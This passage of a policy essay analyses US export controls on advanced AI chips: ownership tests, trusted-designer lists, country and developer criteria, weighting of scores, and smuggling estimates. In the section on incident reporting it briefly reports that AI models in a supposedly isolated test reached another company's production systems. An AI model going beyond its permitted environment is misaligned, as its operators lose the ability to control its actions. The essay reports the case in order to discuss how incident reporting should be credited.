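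Customer checks also depend on the honesty of whoever does them. BIS's January 2026 policy on chips for China requires the recipient to use "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company thus has to screen users on behalf of the US government, and may have to turn away listed companies from its own country. It has an incentive to comply if it wants more chips, but BIS would need an independent way to check whether it did.

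### How much ownership counts

When a government names a company, it must also decide how to treat businesses the company partly owns. Suppose the ownership threshold is 50 per cent. A, a listed firm, owns 60 per cent of B, which owns 60 per cent of C. Two other listed firms own 30 and 25 per cent of D.

Under a majority test, officials restrict a company if a single listed owner holds at least half its shares. They then treat that company as listed when they check the companies it owns. B is restricted because A owns 60 per cent of it, and C is restricted because B owns 60 per cent of it. D is not restricted, because neither of its listed owners holds half its shares.

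Under a proportional test, officials multiply the stakes along the chain and assess each listed owner separately. A's share of C is 0.60 × 0.60, or 36 per cent, so C is not restricted. D is not restricted either.

An aggregated test works down the chain like the majority test but adds together the stakes of all listed owners. Their stakes in D total 30 + 25 = 55 per cent, so all three companies are restricted.

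| Company | Majority test | Proportional test | Aggregated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Restricted (60%) | Restricted (60%) | Restricted (60%) |
| C | Restricted (60% held by B) | Free (36%) | Restricted (60% held by B) |
| D | Free (largest stake 30%) | Free (largest stake 30%) | Restricted (55%) |

BIS chose aggregation for the Affiliates Rule, its suspended extension of the Entity List. According to the law firm MassPoint (2025), the rule counted the stakes of "one or more" listed entities, an approach modeled on a US Treasury rule for financial sanctions.

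The purpose of the designation should determine which test to use. If the worry is that A could order C to hand over its chips, the proportional test gives the wrong answer, because A can usually control B's board and B can usually control C's. If the aim is to keep money from A, the 36 per cent matters more, since it is roughly A's share of any profits that C pays out. D is a harder case. Its two listed owners control it if they vote together, which is likely if both belong to the same military programme and much less likely if they are commercial rivals.

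All three tests use a 50 per cent cutoff. If A sells 11 percentage points of B to a friendly investor, its stake falls to 49 per cent and B is no longer covered. C is then not covered under any test either, though A's proportional share of it has fallen only from 36 to 29.4 per cent. A lower threshold would force A to sell more of B to avoid coverage, but it would also bring in joint ventures where the listed firm is a passive investor.

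Officials could instead ask who controls the company, for example through voting agreements or the right to appoint directors. This test is more relevant to diversion, but the agreements are often private. Holland & Knight reads the November 2026 rule as requiring suppliers to consider control as well as ownership when they identify a customer's ultimate parent. That could be difficult for a company like D. If its 30 and 25 per cent owners were both Chinese, a supplier looking for a single ultimate parent might find none, even though Chinese companies held most of the shares.

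### Lists of the forbidden and lists of the trusted

An exporter who checks only the Entity List can sell to anyone not on it. A list of trusted parties reverses that default, and BIS uses one for companies that design chips and pay a foundry to make them.

BIS wanted to stop designers from understating a chip's performance. One of its earlier warning signs was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A designer could also order a chip just under the limit and pay a different company to package it into something more powerful. The foundry might not know, because its contract could forbid it from analysing the design file.

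In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence for any destination. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has one of two kinds of trusted status. An "approved" designer has applied to BIS and been added to a published list through the End-user Review Committee. An "authorized" designer qualifies by meeting criteria in the regulations. In April 2026 BIS extended the deadline for approval requests to 31 December 2026, and said that applicants may afterwards count as authorized for 180 days.

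Designers can be authorized only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two groups of US partners. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israel. Because the November 2026 rule also narrowed the other ways for a foundry to overcome the presumption, the firm expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

Israel's position is odd. BIS exempts the country from the licence requirement for Group D destinations, and so treats it as safe enough to receive advanced chips, but doesn't let designers headquartered there qualify as authorized. The difference might be justified because a designer can mislead a foundry in ways that a buyer of finished chips can't. But that risk depends on the designer's honesty, and the location of its head office is weak evidence of honesty.

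The Israeli newspaper Globes made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule in *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* The rule put Israel in the middle tier of about 150 countries, even though some of the companies whose chips it restricted develop them in Israel. An American company with engineers in Tel Aviv may qualify as authorized through its US headquarters, while a local start-up with equally good records can't.

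The best defence of the arrangement is that the start-up can still apply for approval. An honest designer faces some paperwork and a delay if BIS judges applicants on their own records and answers quickly. But if BIS leaves applications unanswered, the exclusion amounts to a ban that nobody has had to justify. BIS needs specific facts about a company to put it on the Entity List, but it can deny authorized status to all of a country's designers without a finding about any of them.

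Trusted lists have an advantage against diversion. A smuggler whose company is added to the Entity List can open another one, and officials have to start their investigation again. Under a trusted list, the new company starts with no privileges. This also hurts honest newcomers and helps established companies, which already have trusted status and are less trouble for a foundry to deal with.

A trusted list based on conduct would reduce that unfairness. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that buyers with a strong record of compliance might earn exemptions from licensing if they notify the authorities whenever they resell or move a chip. A Malaysian or Israeli company could meet those conditions as easily as an American one. Newcomers would have no record, but BIS could let them build one through small orders and inspections.

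## Writing criteria that apply to everyone alike

A buyer can build a good record only if it knows what officials will count as one. Whoever writes a criterion decides how much to specify and how much to leave to the officials who apply it. They also choose whether to judge a country or company by its status, capacity or conduct.

### Precise rules and open standards

A precise rule determines the outcome in advance. For example, anyone who can count chips can apply the remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP. An open standard, such as "unacceptable risk of diversion", describes the concern but leaves an official to judge each case.

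Rules take more work to write than standards, because the drafter has to think through cases that haven't happened yet, but they take less work to apply. They are therefore better when the same question comes up often. Exporters screen thousands of customers and need an answer in minutes, so a standard would leave them guessing. There are only about 200 countries, and a government may review each one once in several years, so it can judge them by a standard, provided it writes down its reasons and follows them in the next case.

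A rule that treats countries identically can also have odd effects. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS gave every middle-tier country the same allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027. That is one chip for every 11 people in Malta and one for nearly 30,000 in India. The equal cap makes sense if the aim was to stop any country from assembling a cluster big enough to train the most advanced models, because population is irrelevant to that aim. If the aim was to meet legitimate demand while limiting diversion, the cap was far too loose for Malta or far too tight for India.

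A standard can adapt to such differences, and to people who arrange their business around a number. But officials applying a standard can treat two similar countries differently without anyone being able to prove it. The November 2026 rule on remote access combines a numerical threshold with a standard. According to the National Law Review, BIS can also impose a licence requirement by informing a party that particular items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted use. An operator that rents 700 chips to a Beijing customer stays under the threshold, but BIS can still notify its supplier that a licence is required. This is a sensible backstop if BIS has to explain what was unusual about the case. Otherwise, an honest operator can't rely on the threshold at all.

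### Status, capacity and conduct

A status criterion concerns what a country is, such as a treaty ally or a democracy. A capacity criterion concerns what its government can do, such as whether the law lets officials seize smuggled chips and whether the government has inspectors to find them. A conduct criterion concerns what has happened, such as proven diversion or a refusal to let inspectors in.

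Alliance status is easy to check and hard to fake, because treaties are public and no government joins NATO to get graphics processors. There is also a serious argument that alliance is evidence of enforcement cooperation. A country's export control law doesn't show whether its police will raid a warehouse on a tip from Washington. Allied governments already share intelligence, and they have more to lose than other governments by ignoring such a request. They are also more likely to keep cooperating in a war or a blockade, where most countries have no track record.

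In this argument, alliance is a proxy for cooperation, so its value depends on how closely the two are correlated. Allies don't always cooperate, as the 14 Turkish entries in one 2024 round of Entity List additions suggest. Those that do will also score well on a direct measure, such as the share of requested inspections that took place, so they don't need extra credit for the treaty. The prediction about a crisis is harder to replace with a measurement, and it justifies more caution about sending a non-ally 200,000 chips than 2,000.

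Ignoring alliances also has a drawback. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The directive was neutral in the sense that it treated all foreigners alike, but this meant cutting off a British hospital on the same terms as a hostile intelligence service.

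Regime type has a weaker link to diversion, because an authoritarian government may police its ports strictly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule, also raised the concern that AI could help governments carry out mass surveillance. Regime type matters more for that concern, but evidence of how a government uses surveillance is more relevant still.

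Governments can improve their capacity, which is an advantage of using it as a criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses a criterion of this kind in License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). BIS says the exception lets companies send certain items to specified destinations whose governments have implemented equivalent controls on the same items. In principle, any country that passes and applies such controls can qualify, whether or not it is an ally. But a country may pass a law without enforcing it, and a poor country may have few inspectors because it has few officials of any kind. Comparing the number of inspectors with the number of chips helps with the second problem, since five inspectors may be enough for 2,000 chips but far too few for 500,000.

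Conduct seems the fairest basis because it reflects a government's own choices. But evidence of diversion arrives after the chips have gone, and the amount found depends on how much each government investigates. If one government investigates ten resellers and convicts three, while its neighbour investigates none, a count of proven diversion would favour the neighbour. Refused inspections avoid this problem because the refusal is itself the evidence.

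These points suggest that officials drawing up a list about diversion should rely first on conduct, then on capacity where the record of conduct is thin, and on status only where conduct and capacity are not enough to decide.

### The grounds for the 18 favoured partners

The AI Diffusion Rule is the most ambitious attempt so far to write one scheme for the whole world. BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to any destination, then relaxed the requirement by tier. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19 low-risk destinations (including the United States) and 25 embargoed ones, with all others in a middle tier.

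BIS gave two grounds for the top tier. It wrote that the government in each of those countries "has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and that each has an "ecosystem" that will encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies and partners. BIS listed 18 countries and territories alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

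The ground about diversion is a reasonable capacity criterion, but BIS didn't say which measures it meant or how well they had to work, so a government not on the list could not tell what it lacked. The ground about common interests is closer to a status criterion, since a country can hardly advance the interests of America's partners without being some kind of partner. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also described the group by status, as "18 key allies and partners".

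Six pages later in the same document, BIS repeated the two grounds to justify an exception for model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI system work. The measures now had only to be taken "with a view to" preventing diversion, and the ecosystem had to encourage uses "that may have significant economic benefits", with no mention of common interests. Switzerland, Israel and Singapore could all make a strong case under the economic version, but BIS used the same list of 18 countries. Chips and model weights may well call for different criteria, but different criteria are less likely to pick out exactly the same countries, which suggests that BIS chose the list first and wrote the criteria afterwards.

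Outsiders tried to work out the real criterion. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that middle-tier countries were grouped together because the US government believed they had not yet adopted export controls on chips and computing power like those of the top tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, infers an unofficial "secondary filter" that could keep even a loyal ally out of the top tier if it lacked the institutions or the will to enforce the rules strictly. Both explanations are plausible, and both rest on capacity. But the middle tier included both Switzerland and Yemen, so whatever the criterion was, it didn't distinguish a country that narrowly missed the top tier from one with hardly any enforcement.

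### A line through the European Union

NATO membership can't have been the test for the top tier. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in it, including Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance. Cyprus was in the bottom tier because it is in Country Group D:5. The other 16 were in the middle tier, including Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states, which are all in NATO. CSIS describes Poland and the Baltic states as vigorous supporters of US security initiatives.

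EU law makes the capacity explanation hard to check. A common EU regulation governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, while each member state issues its own licences and enforces the rules itself, so Germany and Poland share much of the law that BIS would have been judging. The case for treating them differently would have to rest on extra national controls, the number and skill of inspectors, or past cases, and BIS published no comparison of these.

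The rule also restricted companies with operations both inside and outside the top tier. According to the regulatory text reproduced online in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a top-tier buyer had to certify, before receiving chips under the main licence exception, that it would not pass them to any entity located or headquartered outside the top tier without permission from BIS. A firm in Munich would have needed that permission to send chips to its own subsidiary in Prague. A company headquartered in Poland could not use the exception for a data centre in Berlin.

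A middle-tier country could improve its terms. If its government gave Washington security assurances, BIS could as much as double its allocation, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Its companies could also apply for a separate status with much higher limits. BIS set those limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, which is a good example of deriving a number from a purpose. But CSIS concludes that the country could not reach the top tier. A capacity criterion loses much of its point if a country that builds the capacity cannot move up a tier.

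### The objections and the end of the rule

The European Commission objected to the division. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU countries represented "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The article also describes strong opposition from the countries affected and from Nvidia and AMD, which argued that the limits could push buyers towards China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq.

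The Commission's complaint bears on whether the tiers were fair, while a chipmaker's complaint about lost sales does not. But the Commission's complaint goes too far if it means that no EU member could be a security risk, because smugglers can operate in Rotterdam as well as in Johor. The better version is that BIS gave no reason for treating Portugal differently from Spain.

CSIS also worries that middle-tier countries might build their own set of AI technologies and drift away from US control. It compares the claim that most of these countries were never going to lead in AI with the claim that they are not allowed to try. Governments can accept losing more easily than being told they can't compete, and that message would weaken the cooperation on which enforcement depends.

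The scheme had one advantage over the lists that replaced it. BIS placed every country at once, so any government could compare its position with its neighbours' and ask for the reason. But this openness also gave the rule more than 100 potential opponents on the day it appeared, compared with five for a list of five countries.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. ABC News and others reported this as a rescission, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it 18 months later, in November 2026, as WilmerHale confirms. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as saying then that the rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows whether the tiers would have reduced diversion. All five countries named in November 2026 had been in the middle tier, where BIS would have presumed approval up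 to the allocation. They now face case-by-case review, with no such presumption and no published allowance.

Between the two rules, Commerce drafted a scheme that sorted orders mainly by size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and advance clearance and on-site inspections for larger installations. Operators with 200,000 or more in one country would have needed assurances from their government and had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. Commerce withdrew the draft in early 2026, and a US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. Size and inspections are good criteria for a control on diversion, and they would have applied to Polish and German buyers alike. The investment condition does not serve that purpose, because paying for a US data centre does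 not make a buyer less likely to lose track of its chips elsewhere.

### Europe's own proposal to name countries

The European Commission has since moved towards naming countries itself. Its 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act includes criteria and a procedure for naming countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopt it.

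A cybersecurity list mainly concerns equipment and software coming into a country, while chip controls concern equipment going out, so the same criterion can have opposite implications for each. A government's sweeping powers over its companies are a danger to a European telecoms operator buying network equipment, because the government could order the supplier to install a backdoor. The same powers may reassure an American official worried about smuggling, because the government could quickly shut down a dishonest reseller. A country could therefore deserve a place on one list and not the other. If BIS copied a European cybersecurity list into its chip rules, it would repeat the problem with D:5, the arms embargo list that it already uses for compute.

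### A neutral wording aimed at one country

A drafter can single out a country without naming it. Malaysia is a convenient example because its figures are unusual. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to lease 628 megawatts of that, or about 18 per cent.

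Suppose an official who wants to restrict Malaysia writes this criterion: "any country whose data-centre capacity grows more than thirtyfold between 2023 and 2027, and where one tenant headquartered in a D:5 country leases more than 15 per cent of it". The criterion names no country or company, anyone can check it, and officials could apply it identically everywhere, but it would probably catch only Malaysia.

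A reviewer can expose the tailoring by removing the name and the figures that identify the target, then redrafting the criterion from its purpose. If the worry is that inspectors will lose track of chips during a rush of new construction, the criterion should measure how much capacity a country adds, and fast growth from a tiny base shouldn't count by itself. If the worry is Chinese access, the criterion should measure how much compute Chinese companies rent, whatever their share of the total.

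A country that had 1,000 megawatts in 2023 and added 3,400, the same amount as Malaysia, would grow only 4.4-fold, and a ByteDance lease of 628 megawatts would be 14 per cent of its total. It would meet neither part of the original criterion, though it would present the same risk. Both countries would meet a redraft that might cover "any country that adds more than 3,000 megawatts in four years and where companies headquartered in D:5 countries lease more than 500 megawatts".

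A criterion that covers only one country isn't necessarily tailored to it, because that country may be the only one that presents the risk. The criterion is tailored if its purpose doesn't explain every detail. Drafters can check a redraft by having an official who doesn't know the intended target apply it, then comparing the resulting list with the one they had in mind.

The same exercise works on the Diffusion Rule. An official given only its two stated grounds, and not the 18 names, would have no basis for including Spain and leaving out Portugal. If the words "the United States" were removed, the ground about common interests would read "the interests of the listing state and its partners", and Beijing could use the same wording for its own list. That ground is honest enough as a statement of whom a government prefers to trade with, but it gives other countries no reason to accept the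 list as a judgement about risk.

### Model criteria for jurisdictions

The following criteria would suit a list meant mainly to stop diversion, except the last, which serves a military purpose and belongs on a separate list. The time limits are illustrative, and how to combine the results into a decision is a separate question.

| Criterion | Purpose | Observable indicator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
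| Legal power to act | Stop diversion | Officials may seize diverted chips and prosecute unlicensed re-export | Statutes and court records |
| Enforcement capacity | Stop diversion | Trained inspectors per 10,000 advanced chips in the country | Staffing records and import data |
| Cooperation with inspections | Stop diversion | Share of requested site visits that took place within 30 days | A log kept by both governments |
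| Chips accounted for | Stop diversion | Share of a random sample that inspectors find on site or trace to a lawful buyer | Exporters' serial numbers and site visits |
| Response to reports | Stop diversion | Share of credible reports that the authorities begin to investigate within 90 days | A log of reports, and case files |
| Military transfers | Keep compute from a hostile military | Confirmed transfers by state bodies to armed forces that the list covers | Procurement records, seized equipment and intelligence |

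The first two rows measure capacity and the rest measure conduct. A government can improve its position on every row without changing its foreign policy. No row is based on how many diversion cases a country has prosecuted, so a government isn't penalized for looking for diversion.

The sample of chips is the most direct measure and the most expensive. If inspectors look for 200 chips and account for 194, they have found 97 per cent, and the missing six may have failed and gone to a recycler. The sample has to be random, and inspectors should give little notice, because an operator with a week's warning can borrow chips from another site. The staffing figure is the easiest to manipulate, since a ministry can raise it by giving customs clerks a new job title.

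Alliance is not a criterion in the table, but officials can still consider what it indicates about a country. A country that has only just begun to import advanced chips will have no inspection log. Until it has one, officials could accept a signed agreement on inspections and shared investigations as provisional evidence. Most allies could easily sign such an agreement, and a non-aligned country such as India could sign one too. Officials would stop counting the agreement as evidence once there were enough inspections to judge by.

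### Model criteria for developers

These criteria serve several purposes, so officials should choose the rows that match the list they are writing.

| Criterion | Purpose | Observable indicator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a military | Keep compute from a hostile military | A military or intelligence body holds half the votes, appoints directors or directs the research | Company registers, contracts and sworn declarations |
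| Evasion record | Stop diversion | Final findings in the past five years that the company or its managers evaded chip controls, under any company name | Enforcement orders and court judgments |
| Customer checks | Stop diversion | Share of rented compute for which the company has verified the customer's ownership | Customer files, sampled by an auditor |
| Security of model weights | Prevent theft of dangerous models | Result of an independent attempt to copy unpublished weights, repeated each year | Testers' reports |
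| Incident reporting | Restrain unsafe development | Share of known serious incidents that the company reported within 72 hours of discovery | The regulator's register, compared with reports from victims and security firms |
| Declared training runs | Enforce an agreed limit | Gap between the computation declared and the computation measured | Chip logs and electricity records |

Military control needs the most careful wording. Under the Diffusion Rule, data-centre operators applying for trusted status had to describe their business and corporate relationships with government or military organisations in Macau and D:5 countries, including direct sales and contracts. This information is useful for assessing applicants, but a military contract is a poor criterion for naming a developer of concern. It would cover a developer that sells translation software to an army's pension office, and American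 developers that work for the Pentagon. The indicator in the table is narrower and concerns who can give the developer orders. It would miss a nominally independent laboratory that does most of its work for an army, so officials might add a threshold for the share of revenue from military research.

The evasion record counts only "final findings", which excludes rumours and open investigations. Officials who have good intelligence but no final finding to cite will have to wait, and some smugglers will continue for a year or two. A temporary measure with a short expiry date could cover that gap. Applying the record to managers as well as the company catches people who close one firm and open another.

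Weight security matters because thieves can copy stolen weights without limit. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more and attached security conditions to storing them abroad. CSIS lists some of the measures, including limits on how fast anyone can extract data and narrow, fixed channels for using the model. The criterion can't sensibly apply to weights that a developer has published, because they are no longer secret. For example, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI scheduled the release of the full weights of its Kimi K3 model for July 2026. Officials who consider such a release dangerous need a separate criterion for it, and they would have to apply it to an American developer that published a comparable model.

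A criterion based on incident counts can easily punish the wrong developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test, had reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. If officials counted reported incidents, this disclosure would count against OpenAI, while a rival that hid a similar failure would have a clean record. Measuring the share of incidents reported on time would reward disclosure instead, but it works only if the regulator can learn of incidents from someone other than the developer. If the failure itself calls for action, officials could restrict the unsafe practice directly and still give the company credit for reporting the failure.

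## Turning criteria into a decision: scores, thresholds and errors

After officials have measured a country against each criterion, they still have to decide whether to list it. A country may have good laws but many missing chips, and someone must decide whether the laws make up for the chips. A common method is to score every country on each indicator, multiply the scores by weights, add them up and list any country whose total reaches a threshold. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is harder to check the choices officials make beforehand, such as the weights and the threshold, which can determine whether a country is listed.

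### How weights change the list

Suppose officials score three invented countries from 0 (no concern) to 10 (greatest concern) and list any country with a weighted average of 4.5 or more.

| Invented scores | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal gaps | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Refused checks | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Unexplained chip imports | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversion rate | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 4.5 (listed) | 4.5 (listed) | 3.5 |
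| **Average with weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35** | 5.7 (listed) | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| **Average with weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15** | 3.3 | 5.3 (listed) | 3.9 |

P's score of 5.7, for example, is 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.35 × 6. P has sound laws and lets inspectors in, but chips go missing there. Q has weak laws and turns inspectors away, though few chips seem to disappear. An official who wants to list only P can argue that results matter more than laws and inspection access, while one who wants to list only Q can argue that a government should answer for what it controls. Both arguments are reasonable, so an outsider couldn't tell whether either official had chosen the country first and the argument afterwards.

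Equal weights don't avoid the problem. Let w be the share of the total weight given to imports and diversion together, divided evenly between them. P then scores 1.5 + 6w and Q scores 6.5 − 4w. P reaches 4.5 only if w is at least 0.5, and Q only if w is at most 0.5, so any value other than 0.5 takes one of them off the list. The result of equal weighting also depends on how officials divide the subject into criteria. If they split "legal gaps" into customs law and criminal law, and gave each country the same score on both, P would fall to 4.0 and Q would rise to 5.0 without any new facts.

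Officials should therefore set the weights before they see which country has which score, and base them on the list's purpose. If the list is meant to prevent diversion, missing chips should weigh more than legal gaps, because missing chips are the harm itself and legal gaps are only a reason to expect it. This favours the weights that put P on the list. But unexplained imports and the diversion rate may include some of the same chips, so weighting both heavily could count those chips twice.

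The people who set the weights will often know the countries already, and anyone at BIS could guess how Malaysia would score on chip imports. Publishing the weights with a date at least prevents later adjustments. Officials can then rerun the scores with other reasonable weights. A country that makes the list under nearly all of them is a safe entry, while P and Q would each need a separate explanation.

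An average also lets a good score offset a very bad one. If a score of 9 for unexplained imports is alarming regardless of the state of the law, officials can add a rule that any score of 9 or 10 triggers a review.

### Counts, rates and scales

To give a country 6 out of 10 for diversion, someone has to convert cases into a score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigators confirm the diversion of 10 chips out of 500,000 in one country and 3 out of 20,000 in another. The larger importer has more diverted chips, but its rate is 2 per 100,000, compared with 15 for the smaller one. A list based on counts would mostly name the countries that import the most chips. Counts are still the right measure of how much compute is reaching China, but a poor measure of how well a country guards its chips.

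Rates based on few cases are unreliable. One fewer confirmed case would cut the smaller importer's rate from 15 to 10, but the larger importer's only from 2 to 1.8. Officials can reduce this problem by combining several years of data. They also need the right denominator. Most chips billed to Singapore never go there, so dividing by the billed total would make its diversion rate look far too low.

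Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that when he ranked countries by AI chip imports relative to GDP, Singapore came third in the world, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. This measure is fairer than total imports, but it would also flag a small country that honestly hosts data centres for its neighbours. To find unexplained imports, officials would have to subtract the chips that inspectors can locate. McGuire presumes that BIS named Brazil because Brazil is setting up large data centres for ByteDance and others. Chips in those data centres would raise Brazil's score on imports relative to GDP, but not on unexplained imports.

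The choice of scale can also change how much a criterion counts, without any change to its stated weight. A country with 15 diverted chips per 100,000 scores 7.5 if a rate of 20 earns a 10, but only 1.5 if officials reserve the 10 for a rate of 100. Tying each grade to something observable makes this choice visible. Ansari does this when grading 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute on a four-point scale, where the top grade requires a working prototype or production system. Where sources disagreed about a mechanism's readiness, Ansari used the more conservative assessment. An agency that lists countries needs a similar rule for conflicting evidence, and it must define "conservative", because caution about security calls for a higher score than caution about false accusations.

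### How many chips smugglers take to China

David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips have grown quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. Its researchers Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 for 2024.

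Grunewald and Fist mainly multiply the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. They assume 38 to 150 vendors, with average sales of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor. They base the vendor range on journalists' reports of about 70 vendors advertising online and on their own searches, which found a similar number. A simulation draws many values from these ranges. Roughly the middle values, 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, would give nearly 120,000 chips a year.

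The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested that each vendor sold only about 200 chips a year on average, so 75 vendors would sell 15,000. They allowed for much higher sales because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. That is reasonable, since large smugglers have reason to avoid journalists, but it means that most of the 140,000 is inferred from a few large deals. They also include a less likely route, in which cloud companies act as fronts and send 40 to 99 per cent of their chips to China. They acknowledge that they modelled how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties.

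Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that lets researchers add up different chip models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100.

Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines two estimates. For the first, it adds up public allegations of diversion, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for errors and for chips that may never have reached China, and scales up the result to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it estimates sales on the Chinese grey market, largely with the vendor method that Grunewald and Fist used. Because of this shared method, the similarity between Epoch's results and theirs is weaker confirmation than it looks.

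| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as Epoch AI reports their model | 2024 | 136,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the resale market | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
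| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimate of diverted chips depends most on the detection rate. Epoch's central assumption is that about 25 per cent of diversion has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (one of its notes gives an upper end of 60). If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, a 10 per cent detection rate would imply a total of 1 million, and an 80 per cent rate would imply 125,000. Epoch based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

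Two cases also account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the indictment's figure of $2.5 billion for purchases by an intermediary from its figure of at least $510 million for servers allegedly diverted to China within a few weeks. The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find the equivalent of about 86,000 of them. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

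### Newer evidence, and what it can support

Several later findings use other methods. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country, and not every server contains restricted chips. But officials could calculate the same gap for every country, so it is a promising indicator.

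C4ADS (2026) counted only what it could document: 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. The 50 shipments are worth less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian customs data, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. C4ADS is a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, so other governments may want to check its work.

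The largest claim comes from Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, if the figure covers only the chips' rated power. If it also includes cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips is smaller. Since a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, 1.5 million of them would equal about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, twice the top of Epoch's range, though over a longer period. SemiAnalysis's figure is hard to compare with the others because, as Tom's Hardware notes, the firm has not disclosed the number of chips.

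Estimates of smuggling's share of Chinese compute are also hard to reconcile. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts smuggled and remotely accessed chips together at almost half. ChinaTalk attributes two-fifths to remote access alone, and Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is about a third of a total that appears to exclude compute rented abroad. Combining the ChinaTalk and Epoch figures would put the share from both sources at about three-fifths.

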